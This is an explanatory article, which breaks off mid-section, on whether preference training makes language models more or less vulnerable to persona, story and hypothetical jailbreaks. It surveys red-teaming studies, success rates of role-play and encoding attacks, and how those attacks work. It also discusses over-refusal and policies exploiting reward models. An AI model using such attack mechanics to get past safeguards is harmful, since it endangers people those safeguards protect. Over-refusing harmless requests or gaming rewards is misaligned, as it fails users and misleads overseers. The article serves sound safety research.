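# Does more preference training make language models more or less exploitable by role-play framings?

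## What preference training does and what role-play framings are

Preference training adjusts a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, using comparisons between answers. People, or other AI models following written principles, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. Developers use it to make models helpful and to make them decline harmful requests. It works fairly well for direct requests, but a model that declines a direct request will sometimes grant it when it is placed inside a persona, a story or a hypothetical. A prompt that gets around safety training, by these or other means, is called a jailbreak. People disagree about whether further preference training makes models more vulnerable to role-play framings, less vulnerable or neither, partly because they use the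 same words for different kinds of training and different measurements.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book).

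The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token method as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for this step in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe most later ones extended. After SFT, the model answers questions in the voice of a helpful assistant, which is itself a role that the model plays by default.

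Imitation has a limit: it shows the model what to write and never what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the missing half. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. From such rankings a second network, the reward model, learns to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

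$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a 2-point lead gives an 88% chance. The training labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the higher scores. The full objective has a second term:

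$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, represented by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and the first term is the average score of the model's answers to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from that copy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the new model favours answers to which the copy assigns low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalised.

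Developers use the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment. The standard explanation, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

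The objective has an exact solution, and it bears on role-play:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time and the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above compliance, the ideal policy refuses about 65% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 93% with $\beta = 0.5$. But the calculation runs separately for each prompt. If the same request is put in a story, and the reward model scores a well-told story as highly as a refusal, both answers get the same factor and the refusal rate stays at the reference model's 20% however small $\beta$ is. Real training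 only approximates this ideal, and what a network learns on one prompt affects its behavior on others, so only experiments can determine how far refusal carries over from plain prompts to framed ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If the reward determines the best policy, then one can read a reward off the policy, and train the policy on the comparisons directly by minimizing

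$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse, and it pushes hardest where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The usual input is a fixed file of pairs, so a framing that is missing from the file gets no direct correction.

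Constitutional AI uses an AI instead of people to judge which answers are less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful. They had it answer harmful prompts, then criticize and rewrite its own answers according to about ten written principles, and they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI judge compared pairs of answers against the principles. They then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) for reinforcement learning, using only the AI's comparisons for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness.

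Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a checker. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* lists the usual checks: comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, running a program's tests, and confirming that the model called the right tool with the right arguments. This stage uses no preference judgments, and rewarding correct mathematical answers doesn't directly train the model to refuse requests.

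Current models go through many such stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that some 2026 recipes for agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty. A newer chat model therefore differs from its predecessor in many ways besides the amount of preference training, and if it also resists role-play better, that alone does not show which difference caused the improvement.

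### Personas, stories and hypotheticals

A role-play framing puts a request inside a persona, a fiction or a hypothetical. With a persona, the user or developer tells the model who to be. The RLHF Book's example is a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. A fiction makes the content part of a story, as in a sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues' paper that asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. A hypothetical changes the facts but not the model's voice, for example by asking how high the tides would run if the Earth had two moons.

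Researchers do not all classify these framings the same way. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks by mechanism and count imagined scenarios as fiction. They add "benign context framing", in which the attacker presents a request as academic research or a controlled experiment. They also observe that attackers often combine these techniques, so different studies' figures for "role-play" may cover different mixtures of them.

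Models cannot simply decline all role-play requests. Novelists need convincing villains, text adventure players want characters to stay in role, and a language teacher may ask for a rude waiter so that the class can practise complaining. In the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text of some kind. Many of those prompts were not for fiction, but a model that refused every story would still have failed many paying users. It would also have shown over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

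A role-play framing therefore cannot serve as the warning sign. The model has to respond to the request inside the framing, while the same training rewards it for playing the pirate or the bear. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user. They told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The two best-known explanations of jailbreaks both fit this situation: competing objectives (instruction-following works against safety training) and mismatched generalization (a model's abilities extend to cases its safety training didn't cover).

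### Four things "more" can mean

In the simplest sense, more preference training means more steps on the same data with the same reward. Extra steps amplify whatever the reward model scores highly. If it penalizes harmful content inside stories, they should help; if it misses such content, they give the policy more time to find that gap. The same number of steps can evidently have different effects. Bai and colleagues plotted crowdworkers' ratings over the course of training and found a tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness in models trained on human feedback. Models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

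A developer can instead add harmlessness data, which are more comparisons where the safer answer is preferred. This makes the model refuse direct requests more often, and it can go too far. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that were over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The researchers expected such a model to be very hard to attack but not very useful. It might also resist role-play framings, but only because it would refuse nearly all requests.

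Preference data can also be widened to cover more personas, genres, languages and conversation lengths, even with the same number of comparisons. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so its willingness to help generalized beyond the examples. If refusal generalizes less well, adding more plain harmful prompts will not make up for missing framings.

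Last, the developer can raise the share of helpfulness data, as Anthropic did in 2022 as a partial remedy for its over-cautious models. The risk is that the model will also become more helpful to people with bad requests. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpful, harmless and mixed data. Those trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, which penalize answers that look helpful but are imprecise or misleading. The mixture therefore affects which answers the reward model can tell apart, as well as how often it favours a refusal.

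Someone who reports that "more RLHF" helped or hurt could mean any of the four, and the answer for role-play could differ for each.

### The framing gap

The framing gap is the refusal rate on direct requests minus the refusal rate on comparable requests in a role-play framing. For example, a hypothetical model is given 100 harmful requests, each written once plainly and once inside a story. Before extra training, it refuses 60 of the plain versions and 40 of the framed ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. Here are three ways the extra training might turn out.

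| | Direct requests refused | Framed requests refused | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After: both rates rise, gap narrows | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| After: direct rate rises, framed rate falls | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| After: both rates rise, gap widens | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A tester who used only plain requests would see a 90% refusal rate in every case. Only the drop in framed refusals from 40% to 25% is a true shift of the weakness, because the extra training has made the model easier to exploit through role-play. With framed refusals at 50%, the model is safer on both plain and framed requests, though framing now helps an attacker more relative to asking outright. It used to raise the attacker's success rate from 40% to 60%, and now raises it from 10% to 50%. People describe both results as "training moved the problem into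 role-play", but they call for different responses because the extra training did harm in the first case and helped too little in the second.

The gap between refusal rates on plain and framed requests is a poor measure by itself, because it is zero both for a model that refuses nothing and for one that refuses everything. Measuring the effect of preference training requires both rates from before and after training, and preferably a set of harmless role-play requests to detect over-refusal.

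### What an attack success rate hides

Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer or just a non-refusing one, depending on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave a risk score. A larger language model checked whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to the language model judge. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

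The score for their one science-fiction framing also varied with the scoring method. Averaged over the three models, it was 66% by keywords, 37.3% by the language model and 0% by the classifier. Without human labels for the individual answers, nobody can tell which score is most accurate. A finding that role-play "works" or "fails" on a given model could therefore depend entirely on the scoring method.

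Judges can also err unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts. In their example two systems both fall to half of all attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. This is awkward for before-and-after comparisons, because preference training changes how a model writes. Bai and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs to explain its objections where earlier models had been evasive. A keyword list built around curt refusals could miss some of those explanations and record them as successful attacks.

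The choice of attacks and requests matters as much, and so does the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps among one benchmark's 160 "harmful" prompts. They also gave the benchmark's plain prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts, not far below the 88% that the benchmark reported for its best jailbreak, though the judges were not identical. If a study gives the story version of a request 50 attempts and the plain version one, part of its framing gap comes from the extra attempts.

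Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal. This assumption suits role-play less well than it suits most other attacks. A model can stay in character as a boastful villain without saying anything that would help someone do harm, yet keyword matching would count that as a successful attack.

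## Anthropic's 2022 test of four kinds of model at three sizes

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports the first large test of preference training against human attackers. Crowdworkers tried to draw harmful answers from 12 language models built at Anthropic, a kind of deliberate attack called red teaming. The researchers published all 38,961 attempts. An earlier public collection held about 5,000 conversations with chatbots of at most 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while Anthropic's largest models had 52 billion.

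The main finding was that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds did not. This finding has little bearing on role-play, because the published attacks don't include the role-play attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found to work.

### The attackers and the models

The attackers were 324 people in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Anthropic asked them to make the assistant "behave badly" on any topic they liked, and they wrote a short description of their plan before starting. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the attacker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure and produced comparisons that Anthropic could train on. Attackers didn't know which model they were talking to.

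All four kinds of model came from the same pretrained networks. The plain model was given one example conversation, just enough to make it answer like a chatbot. The prompted model was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant to imitate. In rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 answers, a preference model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two that scored as least harmful. For RLHF, Anthropic trained the prompted model to score well with the same preference model, so that it would not need to write 16 answers each time.

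| Kind of model | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Rose |

The 52B prompted model drew far more attacks than the rest because Anthropic used those conversations to train the preference models.

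Since RLHF started from the prompted model, comparing the two comes close to a before-and-after test of preference training. But there was only one RLHF model at each size. The network and the preference model grew together, while the amount of preference training was not tested as a variable. The trend therefore suggests that RLHF worked better on bigger models, but it doesn't show what twice as much preference training would have done to any one of them.

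### Only one of the two measures showed the trend

After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Across all models, workers reported success about 35% of the time. As a second measure, the preference model scored every answer for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation.

Attack success, as rated by the workers themselves, had no clear relation to size for any kind of model. The improvement with size for RLHF models appears only in the preference model's scores. This is a problem because RLHF had trained the models to raise those scores, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that good results on this measure were expected by design.

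Anthropic had already found that preference model scores can become unreliable during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a language model against one preference model and checked it with the other. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the preference model used in training gave the higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust, so some of the 2022 trend may well be a real improvement that came from better preference models.

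Noise in the workers' ratings could also have hidden a real trend. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Some workers asked for help with weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from an invented one. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, but controlling for individual skill didn't change the main results.

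On both measures, rejection sampling was the hardest kind of model to attack overall, though at 52B its harmlessness score was no better than RLHF's. The prompted model did about as badly as the plain one on both. This surprised the researchers because the same 14-example prompt had made models less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggest the fixed prompts were less adversarial than live conversation.

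Neither safety method removed the problem. Both RLHF and rejection sampling improved the average, and both still gave some very harmful answers.

### How much of the safety was evasion

Ganguli and colleagues thought rejection sampling did so well partly because its answers tended to be evasive. This was their impression, and they did not count evasive answers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the method's advantage came from evasion.

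Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues later examined the training data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), reading about 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were good answers, meaning that they refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to do anything useful, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. A preference model trained on such pairs can learn which of two answers is better, but it has few examples of a good answer to learn from.

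Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data, using SFT followed by DPO. Models trained on only the helpfulness comparisons refused between 0.08% and 1.4% of unsafe prompts, while those trained on the full data refused between 44% and 63%. The latter also refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts, up from almost none. The researchers counted refusals by matching stock phrases, and some of the matches were apologies for not understanding the question. The experiment shows that data of this kind can teach over-refusal and confusion along with real refusals, though it didn't use Anthropic's models or its exact method.

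### Helpfulness against harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes how Anthropic made its RLHF models, explains why training rewards evasion. On a red-team prompt, "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good score. To give that answer, a model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, which is easier than learning to be useful. Anthropic's over-cautious early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure.

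Anthropic's data collection made this worse. Workers in the red-team task chose the *more* harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. This was a good way to find failures, but after the first turn the data showed only conversations that were going badly, and gave the model almost no examples of handling a harmful request well. The researchers wanted the model to act something like a hostage negotiator, who keeps talking and tries to change the other person's mind. They concluded that future workers should choose the best answer instead.

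To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic trained preference models on different mixtures of the two kinds of comparison. Models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, as did models trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense if the fuller answer usually wins in one set and loses in the other. Mixed training largely solved the problem for big models. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest preference model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion.

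The language models followed the same pattern. Those that Anthropic trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than those it trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues repeated this result when they introduced Constitutional AI later that year. More RLHF could therefore make a model easier or harder to red-team in 2022, depending on the comparisons used in training. Anthropic's mixture had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The last round of collection, which used the newest RLHF models, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team ones.

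The researchers also guessed that a mixed preference model may first sort a conversation into one kind or the other, and then score the answer by the standard for that kind. If so, it could sort a harmful request inside a story as an ordinary writing task. They didn't test this guess. They did notice that their finished model was more likely to write offensive or explicit text when asked to imitate a style, such as when summarizing the plot of the violent novel *Blood Meridian* in the voice of a "valley girl". This observation comes from a few sample conversations, but it is consistent with their guess.

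### The missing role-play attacks

Neither the 2022 results nor the published data separate role-play and hypothetical attacks from direct requests. Reviewers labeled a sample of 1,000 conversations by what the attacker wanted, using a list of 20 labels such as hate speech, violence or bullying. A request for an insult gets the same label whether the attacker asked for it outright or asked for a character to say it.

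In their limitations section, Ganguli and colleagues report that they informally attacked their own models and found successful methods that do not appear in the published data. One was "roleplay attacks" on the RLHF model, which produced harmful and offensive text when they asked it to play a malevolent character. They attributed this to the model's helpfulness. They give no success rate, no comparison with the plain or prompted model, and no results by size, so the attack's success could have been a side effect of RLHF or an earlier weakness that RLHF failed to remove.

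An overall decline cannot settle which. If a share $w$ of attacks use role-play, the overall success rate is

$$(1-w)\,d + w\,f$$

where $d$ is the success rate of direct requests and $f$ that of role-play. Suppose that 2% of attacks use role-play, and that training cuts the success of direct requests from 40% to 10% while raising that of role-play from 50% to 80%. The overall rate falls from 40.2% to 11.4%, which looks like a triumph. If training had instead cut role-play to 10% as well, the overall rate would be 10%, barely different. When $w$ is zero, $f$ drops out of the formula and the overall rate carries no information about role-play at all.

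Crowdworkers had reasons to keep $w$ low. Mechanical Turk paid them per set of five conversations, and elaborate fictions take longer to write. Some saved time by reusing a single template with different words filled in. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, found an average of 1.77 jailbreak tactics per prompt in 500 prompts from Anthropic's data. It found 6.26 per prompt in real users' chat logs, where role-play was among the most common themes. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers had already filtered out prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. Still, the 2022 attacks seem to have been mostly simple.

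Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, a September 2022 memo with the same title as the paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, concludes that red-team data can in a sense "harden" models against various types of attack. That is a reasonable reading for the attacks that workers tried, but it doesn't extend to the one that Anthropic's researchers had tried themselves and left for future work.

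### What later comparisons could do

Later studies filled some of the gaps by classifying attacks by method. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) drew on 28 interviews with people who attack language models, and its categories include fiction and "possible worlds". *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition to hijack AI agents, sorts the attempts into 27 strategies and gives success rates for each. *MapExplorer* (2024) returned to Anthropic's conversations and used a language model to describe the trick in each one, but relabelling cannot recover attacks that nobody recorded.

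The bigger advance was pairing disguised requests with plain versions of the same requests. In 2022 every worker improvised, so no two models faced the same attacks, and a role-play attack had no plain version to compare it with. The training set released with *WildTeaming at Scale* contains harmful requests in both plain and disguised forms, along with harmless prompts that resemble each kind. Testers can use such data to measure the framing gap and over-refusal together. Other researchers tested several companies' models on one fixed set of role-play prompts, which Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused. Once developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training, outsiders could also test the same model before and after preference training. In 2022, only Anthropic could have done this with the models it tested.

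## GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 under the same role-play prompts

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried the same set of attacks, including four role-play prompts, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released in March or April 2023. The best role-play prompt got GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers to 97% of requests, GPT-4 to 75% and Claude to none. However, Claude gave a harmful answer to every request it had refused in role-play when the researchers used some other attack. To explain their results, they proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization, two accounts of jailbreaks that much later work has built on.

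### Requests, attacks and labels

The first set of harmful requests had 32 items, 16 that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report and 16 adapted from conversations published by Ganguli and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the models should have been hard to trick into answering these requests. GPT-4 wrote the second set. The researchers kept only the 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly, and they didn't look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they couldn't have tuned their attacks to it.

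They tried 30 methods on the first set, including a control that sent each request unchanged, and then tried the best three on the second set. Four of the methods were role-play templates, ready-made texts that give the model a character and leave a gap for the request. The templates came from a website where users voted for their favourite jailbreaks. All four also contain detailed instructions and a fixed format for the character's lines, so none of them isolates the effect of role-play.

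The researchers labelled about 5,500 answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and responded to the original request. If the model neither refused nor gave such an answer, they marked the result as unclear. This is stricter than keyword matching, but it doesn't measure whether the answer was accurate enough to be dangerous. They took one answer per prompt, at the model's least random setting, so extra attempts did not inflate the success rates for single methods.

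### The results for role-play

The table gives success rates on the 32 requests, so each request counts for about 3%. The last column shows whether Claude could still answer a harmless question placed inside the same prompt (the answer was "unicorn").

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude answered the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 3% | 0% | Yes |
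| Role-play template A | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Role-play template B | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Role-play template C | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Role-play template D | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Best method without role-play | 69% | 94% | 84% | Yes |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% | 100% | |

The three models refused direct requests at similar rates but differed widely under role-play. With template A, the framing gap in refusals was 94 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 75 for GPT-4 and zero for Claude.

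Wei and colleagues' full results include three successes against Claude for template C, although they write that every role-play attack on Claude had a success rate of zero. Template C adds a further trick to template B, under which Claude refused all 32 requests. The addition probably made the difference, though three answers are weak evidence.

The larger set of 317 requests gives firmer evidence about template A, which succeeded on 86% of them with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Zero successes out of 317 suggests that Claude's true rate for requests of this kind was below about 1%, whereas zero out of 32 is compatible with a rate as high as about 9%.

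GPT-4 also resisted all four templates better than GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so the model that was safer on ordinary requests was also less exploitable through role-play. But the two models also differ in size and pretraining, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from preference training.

The persona's placement also mattered. GPT-4 refused every request under template D when the persona was in the user's message, but the template succeeded 53% of the time when the same persona was in the system prompt, where developers normally give a model its instructions. The same change raised the success rate from 66% to 88% for GPT-3.5, and Claude had no equivalent of the system prompt at the time. OpenAI trained its models to let developers set a persona, so GPT-4 may have refused partly because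 the persona came from the user.

### Competing objectives

Developers train chat models to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. For most prompts, one answer can satisfy all three aims. "Competing objectives" is the idea that a jailbreak makes these aims conflict, so that the model could refuse only by ignoring an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way, and it gives the harmful answer instead.

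The account relies on the fact that models write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Suppose a prompt contains a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer. The model follows it because its training penalized refusing harmless instructions. The answer now has an opening that refusals rarely follow in ordinary text, so the model's pretraining favours continuing over abruptly reversing, and it writes the harmful part too.

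Wei and colleagues checked this by changing single details of their attacks. One attack controlled how the answer opened. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 7 of the 32 requests, but on only 2 when the opening was a neutral greeting. A second attack set style rules that made an ordinary refusal hard to write. It succeeded on 8 requests, and on none when the rules were reversed. For GPT-3.5, the same two changes cut successes from 9 to 1 and from 9 to 0. The drop from 7 to 2 could be chance on its own, but the four results together are good evidence that the attacks worked because of these details, and not just because a long prompt confused the models.

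### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that it never used during safety training. When a prompt calls on one of these abilities, the model may respond as capably as usual but without refusing, which is called mismatched generalization.

In the clearest test, the requests were disguised in an encoding that people can't read at a glance. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the disguised requests and Claude to 38%. The disguise had two parts, and neither part alone produced harmful answers to more than 9% of requests with either model. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to only 3%, because it couldn't understand the encoding and not because of its safety training. Its answers were unclear 91% of the time, and it also failed the harmless question. The weakness appeared in GPT-4, which could read the encoding.

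Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. Each new ability is something else safety training must cover, and competing objectives would remain because the conflict lies in what developers train for. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter built on a weaker model can't flag a message that it can't decode.

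Making safety mechanisms as capable as the model is a less obvious answer to role-play than to encodings. GPT-3.5 could already play a character well, and the newer, more capable models did it less harmfully. To match the model's abilities here, a safety mechanism would have to recognise what an answer could be used for outside the story, which takes judgment more than decoding.

### Which account fits a persona, a story and a hypothetical

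The two accounts lead to different predictions about preference training. If a framing works through competing objectives, training on more comparisons that favour helpfulness should strengthen the attack, and training on more that favour harmlessness should weaken it. If it works through mismatched generalization, training on more plain harmful requests should have little effect, and the developer needs examples that resemble the framing.

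Wei and colleagues classify persona templates as a case of competing objectives. A template contains many instructions on how to play the character, and a refusal would break nearly all of them. The fixed format also makes the answer start with words that a refusal wouldn't naturally follow. Another explanation is that the model is a mixture of personas and the prompt selects among them, but these experiments weren't designed to test it.

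A story framing seems to involve both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. A refusal is an odd way to continue a story, so the goal of producing plausible text competes with safety, and safety training may also have contained few stories. The researchers didn't test fiction. Their closest test asked for the harmful content as an encyclopedia article. They treat requests for familiar kinds of web page as mismatched generalization, since pretraining includes many such pages and safety training may include none. The encyclopedia request worked 38% of the time with GPT-4, 3% with GPT-3.5 and never with Claude. This is one of the few hints in their data that a change of genre worked better on the newer OpenAI model, but it is a weak one, because a slight variant scored 50% on GPT-4 and 53% on GPT-3.5.

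They didn't test bare hypotheticals either. Two later papers, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), cover a related case. Both classify harmful requests presented as education under competing objectives, because the stated purpose strengthens the case for helping. A bare hypothetical has no such purpose, no character to maintain and no genre to continue. If it works as a jailbreak, gaps in the safety data look like the better explanation, though this is an inference from the definitions, not a test result.

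Success rates alone can't settle these cases because both accounts are consistent with the same rate. A better test would check whether the model still internally represents the request as harmful while answering in character. If it does, something outweighed the harm. If it doesn't, safety training didn't generalize to that kind of prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment suited to this question. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, puts both into the same four role-play wrappers, and intervenes on the model's internal computations to find where refusal changes.

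### What training against role-play did for Claude

Wei and colleagues infer from Anthropic's publications that the company had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. This is plausible, since Anthropic staff had reported successful role-play attacks on their RLHF model the year before. But the researchers had no access to the training data and tested no earlier version of Claude, so they have no before-and-after measurement.

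If the inference is right, safety training blocked role-play attacks on Claude but left it open to others. The best combination of other methods succeeded on 84% of the 32 requests, and at least one of the top attacks worked on 99% of the larger set, even though template A contributed nothing. This is the opposite of training making a model more exploitable by role-play, but it doesn't show that training made Claude more vulnerable to the other methods, which may have worked just as well on earlier versions.

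The figure of 100% for "at least one method" is based on 28 different attempts at each request. This is realistic for a persistent attacker, but the figure isn't comparable with the success rate of a single template. Chouldechova and colleagues objected to comparing 50 tries with one for the same reason.

Claude's result also complicates the argument about competing objectives. Claude refused almost without exception when given the templates that Wei and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, which they trace to the training objective itself. They suggest that a full solution may require incorporating human values at pretraining, but whatever Anthropic did was evidently enough to make Claude refuse these particular prompts. So a developer can resolve the conflict for framings that its training data contains, even though the conflict may be permanent in general.

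One drawback of Claude's resistance to role-play prompts is that it failed to answer the harmless question under templates A and D. Wei and colleagues describe this as if it applied to role-play attacks in general, but Claude answered correctly under B and C. In the two failures, Claude seems to have reacted to the template rather than the question. Since this was a single question inside templates that tell the character to be immoral, it doesn't show that Claude would have refused to play a pirate or a rude waiter.

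A model that recognises well-known role-play framings may still be vulnerable to new ones. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) found that automatically written personas raised the share of harmful answers from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2, the next major version after v1.3.

### Competing objectives inside the reward model

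RLHF allows a more direct test of competing objectives, because the reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on different parts of Anthropic's comparison data. They then selected 187 jailbreak prompts from the answers Wei and colleagues had collected, choosing prompts that one model had refused and another had answered harmfully.

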